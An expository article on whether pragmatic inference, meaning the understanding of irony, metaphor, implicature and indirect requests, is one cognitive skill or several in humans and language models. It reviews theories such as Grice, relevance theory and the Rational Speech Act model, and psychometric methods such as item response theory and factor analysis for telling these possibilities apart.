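# Pragmatic inference in language models: one cognitive skill or several?

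## What pragmatic inference is, and what it means to call it one skill or several

Pragmatic inference is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal meaning of the words. The cognitive scientist Edward Gibson gives an example in the MIT News article *When it comes to language, context matters*. Someone asks how a party is going and hears the answer "people are leaving". Late at night, this means that the party is ending and everyone is going home. Early in the evening, it suggests that the party isn't very good. The listener has to work out which is meant from the hour and some knowledge of parties.

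Psychologists disagree about whether people use one ability or several separable ones to make pragmatic inferences. Researchers who test language models, the systems behind chatbots, now face the same question about the models.

### Literal meaning and intended meaning

The literal meaning of a sentence is what its words and grammar convey by convention. The intended meaning is what the speaker wants to get across by saying it. The philosopher Paul Grice made this distinction central to the study of communication. *At the heart of human communication* (Bambini and Lecce, 2025) explains that, in Grice's account, the literal meaning is only a cue to the intended one.

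The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry gives a typical example. Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." She has not said that she isn't going, but Alan will understand that she isn't. To infer this, he needs her words, his own question, the assumption that she is answering it, and the background knowledge that going to a party is not work. If any of these changes, the inference may change too. If Alan had asked what she was doing today, the same reply would tell him only that she is going to work. If she had added that she might be able to leave early, he could no longer conclude that she will miss the party.

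People often leave part of what they mean unsaid, and Levinson (2024), in *The Dark Matter of Pragmatics*, suggests that they do so because speech is slow. Spoken languages carry about 39 bits of information per second on average, yet listeners can easily follow a recording of fast speech at three times its original speed. Speakers can therefore save time by leaving things out and trusting listeners to fill them in. But listeners sometimes fill in the wrong thing. In 1990 the crew of Avianca Flight 052 repeatedly told New York controllers that they needed priority and were running out of fuel, but they never used the word "emergency". In Levinson's reading, the controllers applied an ordinary rule of thumb, that a speaker who avoids the strongest term on a scale does not mean it, and concluded that the situation was not critical. The plane crashed and 73 people died.

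### The main types of implied and non-literal meaning

Linguists sort the ways intended meaning differs from literal meaning into types, or phenomena. The table below lists the ones that matter most for tests of language models. Most of the examples come from *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, by Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), who gave models a set of questions, now known as PragMega, that MIT researchers had written for people.

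| Phenomenon | What the speaker or writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | Says the opposite of what they mean | A father whose children are fighting in the car says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." |
| Metaphor | Describes one thing as if it were another | "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts" |
| Implicature | Suggests something without stating it | "I have to work", as a reply to an invitation |
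| Indirect speech | Makes a request or other move by saying something that literally does something else | A woman points at a full garbage bag and asks her husband, "Are you going out?" |
| Flouted maxim | Openly breaks an expectation about conversation in order to hint at something | Asked about the man she was with last night, Jane praises the coffee shop's latte |
| White lie | Says something false for the sake of a relationship | "I love the gift" |
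| Humour | Ends a joke in a way that surprises but still fits | Offered a pie in four or eight pieces, a customer takes four because she is on a diet |
| Coherence | Leaves the link between two sentences unstated | "Mary's exam was about to start. Her palms were sweaty." |

Grice, who proposed the maxims, held that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate by being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as needed. Jane's remark about the latte is so plainly irrelevant that her friend looks for a reason behind it and concludes that Jane does not want to discuss the man. Other implicatures arise without an open breach of a maxim. Someone who says "some athletes smoke" usually leads the listener to conclude that not all of them do, because a speaker who knew that all of them smoke would be expected to say so.

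These labels overlap, and test designers do not always use them as philosophers do. In Grice's sense, irony and metaphor are forms of implicature. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026), a test of language models in English and Chinese, uses the word much more narrowly. Its implicature questions ask only whether an indirect reply means yes or no. The white-lie category, by contrast, is broader than its name suggests. In one PragMega question, a boy switches off the television, picks up a textbook and tells his mother that he has been "reading". He is trying to stay out of trouble rather than to spare someone's feelings about a present. A score for "implicature" or "deceit" can therefore reflect rather different material in different studies.

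Many explanations of how people understand these phenomena appeal to theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. A child shows it, for example, by predicting that a character will look for a toy where the character wrongly believes it to be. This ability might also help people tell irony from white lies. If a friend who dislikes your T-shirt says "nice T-shirt", the remark could be ironic or a white lie. Bosco, Tirassa and Gabbatore (2018), in *Why Pragmatics and Theory of Mind Do Not (Completely) Overlap*, explain that in both cases the words contradict what the speaker privately believes, but that irony also contradicts what speaker and listener both know. An ironic speaker therefore relies on you knowing what they really think, which a liar needs to hide. Telling the two apart thus seems to require a belief about a belief, which psychologists call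 second-order theory of mind. However, one study of children that Bosco and colleagues review found that second-order theory of mind had no effect on how well the children handled either irony or deceit.

### What the hypothesis claims

Pragmatic inference is one skill if a common ability limits performance on all of these phenomena. A person who has little of that ability should struggle with irony, metaphor and indirect requests alike, and anything that strengthens or damages it should affect them all. Pragmatic inference is several skills if at least two abilities contribute to it and can vary independently. Psychologists call such abilities dissociable, meaning that one can improve or be damaged without the other following.

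The one-skill view allows scores to differ between phenomena. Irony may simply be harder than metaphor, so a single ability can be enough for metaphor but too little for irony. Either view is compatible with everyone finding irony harder. The one-skill view has trouble explaining reversals, where one person reliably understands irony but misses indirect requests and another does the opposite.

Both views allow that things other than pragmatic skill affect the scores. Someone who reads poorly or has a small vocabulary will do worse on every written test of pragmatic inference, so the scores will share a common source that isn't a pragmatic skill.

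### Questions about language, about the mind and about scores

Discussions of the hypothesis often run together a question in linguistics, a question in psychology and a question of measurement.

Linguistically, the phenomena clearly differ in kind, at least in how they are described. Katsos and Kissine (2025), in *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models*, argue that words such as "irony" and "implicature" name a relation between two sentences, the one the speaker uttered and the one a theorist would use to spell out what the speaker meant. This definition does not refer to any mental process. For example, "Nice T-shirt" is ironic when it conveys that the T-shirt is lousy, but saying outright that the T-shirt is lousy conveys the same message without irony.

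The psychological question is whether people use different mental processes for different phenomena, and Katsos and Kissine mainly object that researchers have tended to infer the answer from the linguistic labels. They describe experiments in which a listener sees four cards with pictures of fruit, while the speaker sees only three of them. The speaker asks for the card with pears. In the critical trials, the only card that shows nothing but pears is hidden from the speaker. A listener who attends only to the wording will choose that card, reasoning that a speaker who wanted a card with pears and something else would have mentioned the other item. A listener who first considers what the speaker can see will choose a different card. Most adults took the speaker's view into account, but 20 to 25 percent of responses followed the wording alone, and the same person sometimes switched between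 the two approaches. In one of the experiments, adults took the speaker's view correctly 93 percent of the time when no implicature was involved, compared with 75 percent in the critical trials. An inability to take the speaker's view therefore probably doesn't fully explain why adults sometimes relied on the wording alone. The single label "implicature" can evidently cover more than one mental process.

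The measurement question is whether people or models that score well on one phenomenon also tend to score well on the others. This is the easiest of the three questions to investigate, and its answer is relevant to the psychological question but doesn't settle it. Two distinct processes may produce correlated scores, for instance because years of reading improve both. Scores may also diverge for reasons unrelated to pragmatics. In PragMega, a coherence question has two possible answers and a metaphor question has five, so a guess is much more likely to be right on the coherence question.

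If there are several skills, they might correspond to the linguist's labels, such as irony and metaphor. Some classifications are organised that way. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a catalogue of language model capabilities, lists implicature and indirect speech on separate lines under pragmatic competence and puts irony, metaphor and humour together on another. But the skills could equally be divided in ways that don't match the labels. Bambini and Lecce note that metaphor seems to depend more on vocabulary and irony more on social understanding, which would separate two items that the catalogue groups together. Metaphor may itself involve more than one skill. Katsos and Kissine cite a study in which 9-year-olds understood metaphors based on physical resemblance but had difficulty with metaphors about psychological traits. For adults, the MIT team's *Three distinct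 components of pragmatic language use* reports components concerning social conventions, intonation and reasoning from knowledge of the world, none of which is a traditional label.

### Why the question arises for language models

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. Hu and colleagues tested models with multiple-choice questions. They gave each model the story, the question and a numbered list of answers, and counted as its answer the number to which it assigned the highest probability of coming next. Researchers can also have the model write out its choice.

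Averaging results over several phenomena gives a single score for pragmatic ability, but that score is informative only if the tasks measure the same thing. Two models could each average 75 percent, one by answering 95 percent of indirect-speech questions and 55 percent of irony questions correctly, and the other with those figures reversed. The average would not show this difference, which a user would want to know about. This is a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what its designers intend it to measure. Part of the evidence for construct validity is that a test's scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities, and only with those.

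Cao and colleagues point out that a model that takes an indirect refusal literally may go ahead with something the user has just turned down, and a model that treats a complaint as a statement of fact may offer information when it should apologise. If avoiding these errors takes different skills, a developer can infer little about one from a model's good record on the other.

Models may also divide the work differently from people. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) cautions against assuming from the outset that language models' behaviour matches intuitions about human behaviour, and the way models learn gives some reason for this caution. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may learn some of the phenomena better than others from text. A story in which someone says "it's cold in here" may go on to mention that somebody closed the window,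 which shows what the speaker wanted, but writers seldom explain why a character told a polite lie. Intonation, one of the three components in the MIT results, is mostly missing from written text, so a model trained only on text has little chance to develop that skill in its human form.

Models' pragmatic abilities may also divide in ways that a list of phenomena would not suggest. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared how well models judge whether a response is appropriate with how well they produce an appropriate response. One task used questions with a false assumption built in, such as how old the current king of France is. Across this and two other tasks, many models were much better at judging than at producing, and a correct judgment on an item did not reliably predict a correct response to the same item. Some of that gap may come from the design,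 since the judging prompt in the false-assumption task stated the false assumption outright and the producing prompt did not. Still, a test that used only multiple-choice questions about what a speaker meant would not detect this kind of division, however many phenomena it covered.

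## Theories of pragmatic understanding and how many skills they imply

Philosophers and linguists developed the main theories of pragmatics to explain how people understand each other, and they rarely mention test scores. To predict scores from a theory, one has to work out what it requires of a listener and whether those requirements are the same for irony, metaphor and indirect requests. Grice's account, relevance theory and the Rational Speech Act model each describe a single way of reasoning that covers many phenomena. Other theorists divide pragmatic understanding into parts, though they disagree about how to divide it.

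### Grice's reasoning from cooperation

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, placed the maxims under a more general cooperative principle that speakers should contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He saw talk as one kind of rational behaviour. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six, and people similarly expect a speaker to give neither too little information nor too much.

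These expectations let a listener infer from a remark what the speaker must be thinking. In one of Grice's examples, a driver standing by a stopped car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell. The passer-by knows the driver can work this out and does nothing to stop him, so the driver can conclude that this is what the passer-by means.

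Grice applied the same pattern to figures of speech. A man whose friend has betrayed his secret to a business rival says, "X is a fine friend." His listeners know he doesn't believe this, so he must mean something else, most obviously the opposite. "You are the cream in my coffee" is also plainly false, but its opposite is too obvious to be worth saying, so the listener looks for some way in which the person resembles cream. Irony and metaphor therefore share a first step, noticing that the speaker can't mean the words literally, but differ in how the listener then works out the intended meaning. Grice also imagines a listener doing both in turn, first interpreting the remark about cream as "You are my pride and joy" and then, ironically, as "You are my bane".

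Someone who could not take the first step would do badly on both phenomena, but someone who takes it easily might still be good at finding opposites and poor at finding resemblances. Grice's account is therefore a reason to expect the two scores to correlate, but not to expect a strong correlation. The account also does not specify what happens in the listener's head. Although researchers have since written Grice's steps into prompts for language models, Grice required only that an argument could replace the listener's intuition, not that the listener actually go through the argument.

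### Relevance theory

Sperber and Wilson, in *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, doubt that listeners normally reason in Grice's steps. Infants seem to communicate by inference before they can talk, and surely do not construct such long arguments. Sperber and Wilson replace Grice's maxims with a single notion, relevance. A remark's relevance increases with how much it improves the listener's knowledge and decreases with the mental effort needed to understand it. A speaker who addresses someone gives them grounds to presume that the remark is worth their attention and as relevant as the speaker's abilities and preferences allow.

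A listener who presumes this can consider interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first one that is relevant enough. Suppose Peter asks whether he can trust John to defend the interests of the Linguistics Department, and Mary answers, "John is a soldier!" The question has already brought loyalty and obedience to mind, so Peter reaches the idea that John identifies with his team's goals and stops there, without considering whether John is in the army. If Peter had asked what John does for a living, the same procedure would have led him to the literal meaning first.

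In relevance theory, listeners use one procedure to understand both metaphor and literal meaning, whereas in Grice's account of metaphor they first see that the literal meaning is false. They use the same procedure to work out whom "he" refers to and which sense of an ambiguous word the speaker has in mind. Relevance theory therefore suggests that scores on a wide range of tests should be related, with no sharp boundary between pragmatic tests and tests of ordinary comprehension in context.

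Sperber and Wilson also argue that the procedure belongs to a dedicated mental mechanism, a specialised part of the general ability to read minds. One of their reasons is that people can say far more things than they can do. An observer can often guess why someone is running towards a bus, because there are few plausible reasons, but a speaker could mean any of a great many things. Sperber and Wilson also point out that two-year-olds take part in conversation although they fail standard false-belief tests. If they are right about the mechanism, scores on pragmatic tests should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on theory-of-mind tests. They believe that evolution produced this mechanism, so their argument gives no direct reason to expect one in a language model.

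Irony complicates the prediction. Sperber and Wilson cite a well-established correlation between understanding irony and second-order theory of mind. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023), in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, add that an ironic speaker also expresses a dismissive attitude towards the words, which the listener has to recognise. A listener might follow the relevance procedure correctly and still miss this attitude, so irony scores could correlate somewhat less with scores on other pragmatic tasks even if a single procedure underlies them all.

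### The Rational Speech Act model

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model turns Grice's idea of a rational speaker into a calculation. As Goodman and Frank describe it in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, the model starts from an imaginary listener who takes everything literally, which keeps speaker and listener from reasoning about each other endlessly. The speaker chooses words according to how well they would inform this literal listener. The actual listener then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities given new evidence, to infer what such a speaker would be talking about.

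The basic model has three equations, in which *w* is a possible state of the world and *u* is an utterance:

Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ true(u, w) × P(w)

Speaker: S(u | w) ∝ exp(α × log L₀(w | u))

Pragmatic listener: L(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) × P(w)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need to be scaled to add up to 1. P(w) is the probability the listener gave world *w* before hearing the utterance, and true(u, w) is 1 if utterance *u* is literally true in *w* and 0 otherwise. The number α is the speaker's rationality, or how strongly she prefers the more informative utterance.

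Suppose a speaker has opened every letter in a pile and tells a listener how many contain cheques. Either some but not all of them do, or all of them do, and the listener starts out thinking these are equally likely. The speaker can say only "some" or "all", and α is 1. "Some" is literally true in both cases, so a literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 0.5. A literal listener who hears "all" is certain that every letter contains a cheque.

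The speaker considers how the literal listener would interpret each word. If not all the letters contain cheques, "all" would be false, so she says "some". If all of them do, he would give that a probability of 0.5 on hearing "some" and 1 on hearing "all". With α set to 1, she chooses each word in proportion to these probabilities, so she says "some" one time in three. On hearing "some", the pragmatic listener compares how likely she was to say it in each case, 1 against 1/3, which gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of "not all".

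| | Some but not all | All |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before anyone speaks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Literal listener, on hearing "some" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Speaker's probability of saying "some" | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pragmatic listener, on hearing "some" | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A more rational speaker makes the inference stronger. The probability of "not all" rises to 0.83 with α at 2 and to 0.94 with α at 4.

Unlike Grice's maxims, the model makes numerical predictions. In one experiment that Goodman and Frank review, people divided $100 among a few geometric shapes to bet on which one a speaker meant. The average bets closely matched the model's probabilities, which took into account a separate measurement of which shapes people expected a speaker to mention.

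### Adding topics, emotions and social goals

The basic model can't explain why anyone would say something false. To deal with figures of speech, researchers let the listener be unsure about the speaker as well as about the world, and infer both together:

L(w, s | u) ∝ S(u | w, s) × P(s) × P(w)

Here *s* stands for something about the speaker, such as the topic she has in mind. She cares only whether the listener ends up with the right idea about that topic. If she wants to convey how she feels about a price, it doesn't matter to her if the figure she gives is wrong.

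Goodman and Frank give the example of someone who complains that her kettle cost $1,000. Suppose, with invented figures, that one kettle in a hundred costs $1,000 and the rest cost $50, and that 90 percent of people who paid $1,000 are annoyed, compared with 20 percent of those who paid $50. The speaker can name only these two prices, is equally likely to be talking about the price or her feelings, and has an α of 1. When she says "$1,000", the listener's estimate of the probability that she is annoyed rises from 21 to 67 percent, but the estimated probability that she really paid $1,000 is only 7 percent. The listener can therefore infer that she is probably exaggerating and probably annoyed, without a special rule for exaggeration.

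For the metaphor "John is a shark", the possible topics are features of John, such as how vicious he is or how likely he is to swim underwater. For irony, researchers describe the speaker's emotion by its strength as well as by whether it is good or bad. Someone who calls a storm "lovely weather" conveys a strong feeling, and the listener can tell from the storm that the feeling is bad. For politeness, researchers assume different goals for the speaker. If she values the listener's feelings as well as accurate information, she may praise a gift she dislikes, and a listener who knows this will treat "I love the gift" as weak evidence that she loves it.

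Goodman and Frank report that the versions for exaggeration, irony and simple metaphor account for almost all the explainable variation in how people interpret such remarks. This is a considerable success for a unified theory of pragmatics, but it is much less clear whether it is also evidence for a single pragmatic skill.

### Linguistic-pragmatics and social-pragmatics

Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos (2017), in *The Contribution of Grammar, Vocabulary and Theory of Mind in Pragmatic Language*, propose that there are two kinds of pragmatic task, which require different sets of abilities. They hoped to explain why findings from studies of autistic children had conflicted over whether language or theory of mind causes pragmatic difficulties. What they call linguistic-pragmatics requires only grammar, vocabulary and a grasp of conversational norms, while social-pragmatics also requires theory of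 mind.

In their example of linguistic-pragmatics, a child looks at a picture in which all the apples are in boxes and hears that "some" of them are. To object, the child has to know that "all" is more informative than "some" and that speakers should be informative. The child doesn't need to work out what the speaker believes, because they can both see the picture. Their example of social-pragmatics is a story in which David puts eggs into a cake mixture with the shells on, and his father says, "What a clever boy you are, David!" A child who doesn't consider what the father thinks may conclude that he mistakenly believes David is clever.

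Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos say they are dividing communicative situations rather than phenomena such as implicature and irony. Judging whether a speaker has been informative enough can also require theory of mind, for instance when the speaker knows only part of the facts.

Suppose the speaker has opened only a few of the letters, and all of those contained cheques. She can't safely say "all", so she says "some" whether or not the unopened letters contain cheques. A listener who knows this learns nothing about the unopened letters from the word and should stay at 0.5, while a listener who ignores what she has seen will go to 0.75, as before. Goodman and Frank describe an experiment of this kind in which people's judgments depended on what the speaker had been able to see, as the RSA model predicted. So a test of implicature could include two questions about "some", only one of which requires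 the listener to think about another person's knowledge.

Rubio-Fernandez, Berke and Jara-Ettinger, in *Tracking minds in communication*, argue that even the simpler case involves the speaker's mind, because listeners track speakers' minds while processing single words. If a display contains a large circle, a small circle and a small star, people who hear "the small…" look at the small circle before they hear the noun. They seem to reason that a speaker who meant the only star wouldn't have needed an adjective. On this view, understanding an ordinary adjective involves some social reasoning.

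This objection weakens the claim that linguistic-pragmatics involves no social reasoning, but it doesn't remove the division, because the two groups of tasks could still require different kinds of social reasoning. Rubio-Fernandez and colleagues describe brief representations of what another person is attending to or is likely to find ambiguous, which they distinguish from the more elaborate reasoning about beliefs and desires that classic theory-of-mind tests measure. A person could be good at the first and poor at the second, and so score well on one group of tasks and poorly on the other.

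### Earlier ways of dividing pragmatics

Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos trace their proposal to several older distinctions. The closest is in Sperber (1994), *Understanding verbal understanding*, which describes three strategies a listener might use. In one example, Carol and John are at a party, and Carol says, "It's late." A naively optimistic John accepts the first interpretation that is relevant to him. If he has been worrying about an overdue delivery, he will think she means the delivery. A cautious John asks whether Carol could have expected him to think of that. She doesn't know about the delivery, so he moves on to another interpretation, that they should get home to the babysitter.

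A listener using the third strategy allows for dishonesty. Suppose Carol is bored and wants to leave. She hopes John will believe that they have to hurry back for the babysitter, but she has secretly arranged for the babysitter to stay an hour longer, and John has found out. To understand her, he must recognise what she wants him to believe even though he knows it is false and knows that she knows it. Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos say the three strategies require no theory of mind, first-order theory of mind and second-order theory of mind, respectively. Sperber himself posits a higher order, since he holds that a fully competent listener represents the speaker as intending him to know what she intends him to believe.

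All three strategies use the same search for relevance, but more sophisticated listeners test each interpretation more strictly. In *Pragmatics and epistemic vigilance*, Mazzarella (2015) suggests that the advanced strategies arise when one comprehension procedure interacts with a separate capacity for guarding against misinformation. If so, many people might understand honest remarks but miss deceptive ones, while nobody should reliably do the reverse. Friendly, straightforward test items could fail to reveal this difference because, according to Sperber, even competent adults often get by with the optimistic strategies.

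The linguist Stephen Levinson makes a different distinction, which he develops from Grice. Generalized inferences normally accompany a form of words, as "not all" accompanies "some", while particularized inferences depend on the occasion, as when "I have to work" means that Barb will miss the party. Bultinck (2001), in *Review of Levinson, Presumptive Meanings*, explains that Levinson derives generalized inferences from a few rules of thumb. If someone says that there is a blue pyramid on a red cube, the listener presumes that there isn't a cone on it too, because the speaker would have mentioned the cone. The listener also presumes that the pyramid touches the cube, because that is the typical case. An unusual description, such as "cuboid block", suggests that the block is not an ordinary cube.

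Since these generalized inferences do not depend on assumptions about the particular context, a listener could in principle be good at them and poor at one-off, or particularized, inferences. Levinson held that the particularized kind needs a separate theory. His claim that listeners draw generalized inferences automatically is more doubtful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* entry, experiments suggest that some interpretations may be automatic, but that reasoning plays a larger part than theorists originally assumed. Some particularized inferences may also be automatic when the context makes them obvious, so the two kinds may not correspond to two mental processes.

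The philosopher François Recanati places the division earlier in understanding. In *Primary pragmatic processes*, Recanati (2003) observes that a listener who hears "She is smaller than John's sister" has to settle who "she" is before having a complete statement to reason from. He calls this kind of adjustment a primary process, and holds that people are normally aware only of its result. A secondary process derives a further message from the completed statement, and people can explain how they derived it if asked. In *Relevance-theoretic objections*, Recanati (2010) disagrees with relevance theorists over whether primary processes involve inference. In his view, listeners reason about a speaker's beliefs and intentions only when the ordinary, unreflective interpretation gives an odd result.

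Recanati's division would be hard to detect with a test like PragMega. Most of the questions are about a further message, so they would fall into the same category. Metaphor might be an exception, if understanding it means adjusting the sense of a word before the statement is complete.

### Why a shared formalism need not mean a shared skill

RSA uses one set of equations for implicature, exaggeration, metaphor, irony and politeness, but Goodman and Frank do not conclude that one skill handles them all. They present RSA as a description of what a listener computes, and note that a mind could carry out the computation in many ways. For example, an adult might get from "some" to "not all" by remembering how people use the word, but work out an unfamiliar metaphor by considering what else the speaker could have said. The equations could describe both results. An injury that affected only the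 ability to consider alternatives would then stop the adult from understanding the metaphor without affecting the implicature.

Even if people did use the same process each time, they would need different knowledge. Understanding "John is a shark" requires knowing what people associate with sharks, whereas the kettle example requires knowing roughly what kettles cost. Studies of children show how such knowledge can matter. In one that Goodman and Frank cite, most 5-year-olds accepted the statement that some of the horses had jumped over a fence when all three had. But 3-year-olds show signs of making similar inferences in simple games. For example, a child who sees a face with glasses and another with glasses and a hat might take "my friend has glasses" to mean the face without the hat. One explanation is that young children can do the reasoning but don't readily think of "all" as an alternative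 to "some".

The equations give the same result. If the listener with the letters doesn't realise that the speaker could have said "all", he expects her to say "some" in either world, and his probability for "not all" stays at 0.5. Prior beliefs also matter. A listener who was already 90 percent sure that all the letters contained cheques would raise the probability of "not all" only from 0.10 to 0.19. Two people who reason equally well could therefore get different scores, and each could do better than the other on a different phenomenon.

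The evidence for RSA also doesn't settle the question about skills, because the betting experiment compared the model with averages over many participants. An average can match the model for both implicature and irony even if different people do well on each. A stronger test would estimate α for each person separately from their answers about implicature and about irony, and see whether the two estimates agree. People might also differ in how many rounds of "what would she think I think" they go through. Goodman and Frank mention a study in which about 15 percent of participants seemed to go through more rounds than the basic model includes. If those people also did better on irony and politeness, a shared skill would be a reasonable explanation.

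Scores can be correlated even when the processes behind them are separate. This will happen with Recanati's primary and secondary processes, because the secondary ones need the output of the primary ones. A reader who can't work out who "she" refers to will probably miss the implicature too.

Gibbs and Colston (2020) argue in *Pragmatics Always Matters* that what counts as understanding depends on the task, so theories may have to be task-specific. Reading a sentence quickly, paraphrasing it and judging whether it is ironic require different kinds of attention. If Gibbs and Colston are right, none of the theories in this section can predict a test score without an account of the test. The predictions below therefore assume that the tests all use the same task and that researchers have allowed for differences in reading ability.

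| Theory | Expected pattern of scores | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and maxims | Irony and metaphor scores rise and fall together, but not perfectly | No relation between them |
| Relevance theory | One broad cluster, partly separate from theory of mind, with irony possibly set apart | Pragmatic scores follow theory of mind more closely than they follow each other |
| Rational Speech Act model | No fixed pattern: one cluster if people differ mainly in reasoning, several if they differ mainly in knowledge | Wrong predictions about interpretations, rather than any particular set of correlations |
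| Linguistic- and social-pragmatics | Two groups, divided by whether the situation requires theory of mind | Theory of mind makes no more difference to the social group than to the linguistic one |
| Naive, cautious and sophisticated strategies | People who manage the harder items also manage the easier ones | People who understand deceptive remarks but reliably miss honest ones |
| Generalized and particularized inferences | "Some, not all" separates from one-off hints | "Some, not all" is as closely related to one-off hints as to other generalized inferences |
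| Primary and secondary processes | Trouble in completing a statement spreads to its implicatures, but not the reverse | People who grasp implicatures without grasping the statements behind them |

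## How test scores can show one skill or several

The theories above predict different patterns of scores, but most patterns have more than one possible explanation. Researchers have four main ways to narrow down the explanations. They can compare accuracy on different phenomena, or check whether test-takers who do well on one phenomenon also do well on the others. They can also train people or models on one phenomenon and see whether performance on the others changes, or look for damage that impairs one ability and spares another.

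### Accuracy on different phenomena

Suppose a language model correctly answers 88 percent of questions about indirect requests but 50 percent of questions about irony. It may lack a skill for irony, or the irony questions may be harder.

Test designers often deal with difficulty by using item response theory. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains that this approach treats a correct answer as a random event whose probability depends on the test-taker's ability, and that it allows some questions to be harder than others. The simplest version is:

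P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The probability P is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100 percent as ability rises further. Suppose there is only one pragmatic ability, and indirect requests have a difficulty of −1 and irony a difficulty of 1.

| | Indirect requests | Irony | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with an ability of 1 | 88% | 50% | 38 points |
| Model with an ability of 3 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

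The models differ only in how much they have of the same ability. The gap between them is smaller on indirect requests because the stronger model has almost no room left to improve there. Someone who saw only the percentages might wrongly think that the stronger model has acquired a special irony skill that the weaker one lacks.

This problem isn't limited to scores near 100 percent. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate it with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes if you start at 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if you start at 60. Psychologists rarely know how a hidden ability translates into a score, so they can conclude little from a gap that widens or narrows. A crossover, in which each of two models beats the other on one phenomenon, is more informative because no stretching or squeezing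 of the scale can remove it. If there is only one ability, the model with more of it should do at least as well on both phenomena.

Researchers use state-trace analysis to look for such reversals across many groups or conditions at once. They plot the average score on one task against the average score on another, with one point for each group or condition. If a single ability determines both scores, the points should lie on one curve that never turns downward, whatever its exact shape.

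Jarvis, Keage and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, applied this method to two influential studies. One had found that people with psychopathy and people with damage to part of the frontal lobe were worse than healthy people at inferring feelings but not at inferring beliefs, which seemed to show two separate abilities. The other had compared age groups. The results of both studies were consistent with a single rising curve. Jarvis and colleagues then analysed the answers of 114 older adults to questions about videos of sincere, sarcastic and lying speakers, and these points clearly departed from a single curve. They think the results differed partly because the earlier studies had few conditions, and so few opportunities to reveal a departure.

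Even a clear departure shows only that more than one thing affects the scores. Jarvis and colleagues note that it could come from a single process with two settings, such as how convincing an inference seems and how convincing it must be before the person answers "yes".

### Correlations across test-takers

With scores from many test-takers, researchers can use factor analysis. This method explains the correlations between tests by a smaller number of factors, which are unobserved variables that researchers infer from the way scores rise and fall together. Kearns gives the basic model:

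x = Lf + e

Here *x* is the list of one test-taker's scores and *f* is the test-taker's level on each factor. *L* contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test is linked to each factor. The error *e* covers everything else, including luck and any skill that only one of the tests requires. If a test loads on only one factor, the score equals the loading times the test-taker's level on that factor, plus error.

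In a hypothetical example with four tasks, irony and white lies load on a social factor, while metaphor and "some, not all" inferences load on a language factor. All scores and factors have the same spread, and every loading is 0.8. The correlation between two tasks on the same factor is then the product of their loadings, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For tasks on different factors, the correlation is this product times the correlation between the factors.

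| Pair of tasks | Only one factor | Two factors correlated at 0.3 | Two factors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony and white lies | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Metaphor and "some, not all" | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Irony and metaphor, or any other mixed pair | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

The two clusters are easy to see if the factors correlate at 0.3. If they correlate at 0.9, the mixed pairs' correlations are only 0.06 lower than the others, and a small study would be unlikely to detect the difference. A correlation of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.11 with 30 test-takers and about 0.02 with 1,000. When the factors correlate at 0.9, though, the distinction between them may not matter much in practice, because a test-taker's level on one would predict 81 percent of the variation in the other.

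The same correlations also fit a model with a general factor, on which all four tasks load, and a narrower factor for each pair. If the original factors correlate at 0.3, the general factor accounts for 19 percent of the variation in each task and the narrower one for 45 percent. If they correlate at 0.9, the figures are 58 and 6 percent. The correlations can't distinguish two related skills from one general skill with two specialised additions, but they do show how much the tasks have in common, which is often more useful to know.

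In an exploratory factor analysis, researchers estimate every loading and see which tests group together. In a confirmatory one, they decide beforehand which tests should load on which factor and set the other loadings to zero. Wilson and Bishop (2019), in *If you catch my drift*, took the confirmatory approach with 120 adults. Before collecting the data, they registered their prediction that a test of implicature and three other social tests would load on one factor, and that vocabulary, grammar and story comprehension would load on another.

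A one-factor model is a two-factor model whose factors correlate perfectly, so the two-factor model always fits at least as well. Wilson and Bishop therefore tested whether it fitted better by more than chance would explain, and it did. The fit improved again when they moved story comprehension to the social factor, but they made that change after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation in a new group of people. They had also simulated 10,000 datasets to check that 120 people would be enough. The two-factor model came out better in 9,989 of them, but the simulated factors correlated at only 0.2, which made them easy to tell apart.

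In an exploratory analysis, researchers also have to choose the number of factors. One common method is parallel analysis, in which they generate random scores for the same number of tests and test-takers and keep only the factors that explain more variation than their counterparts in the random data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied this method to the scores of 156 language models on general benchmarks.

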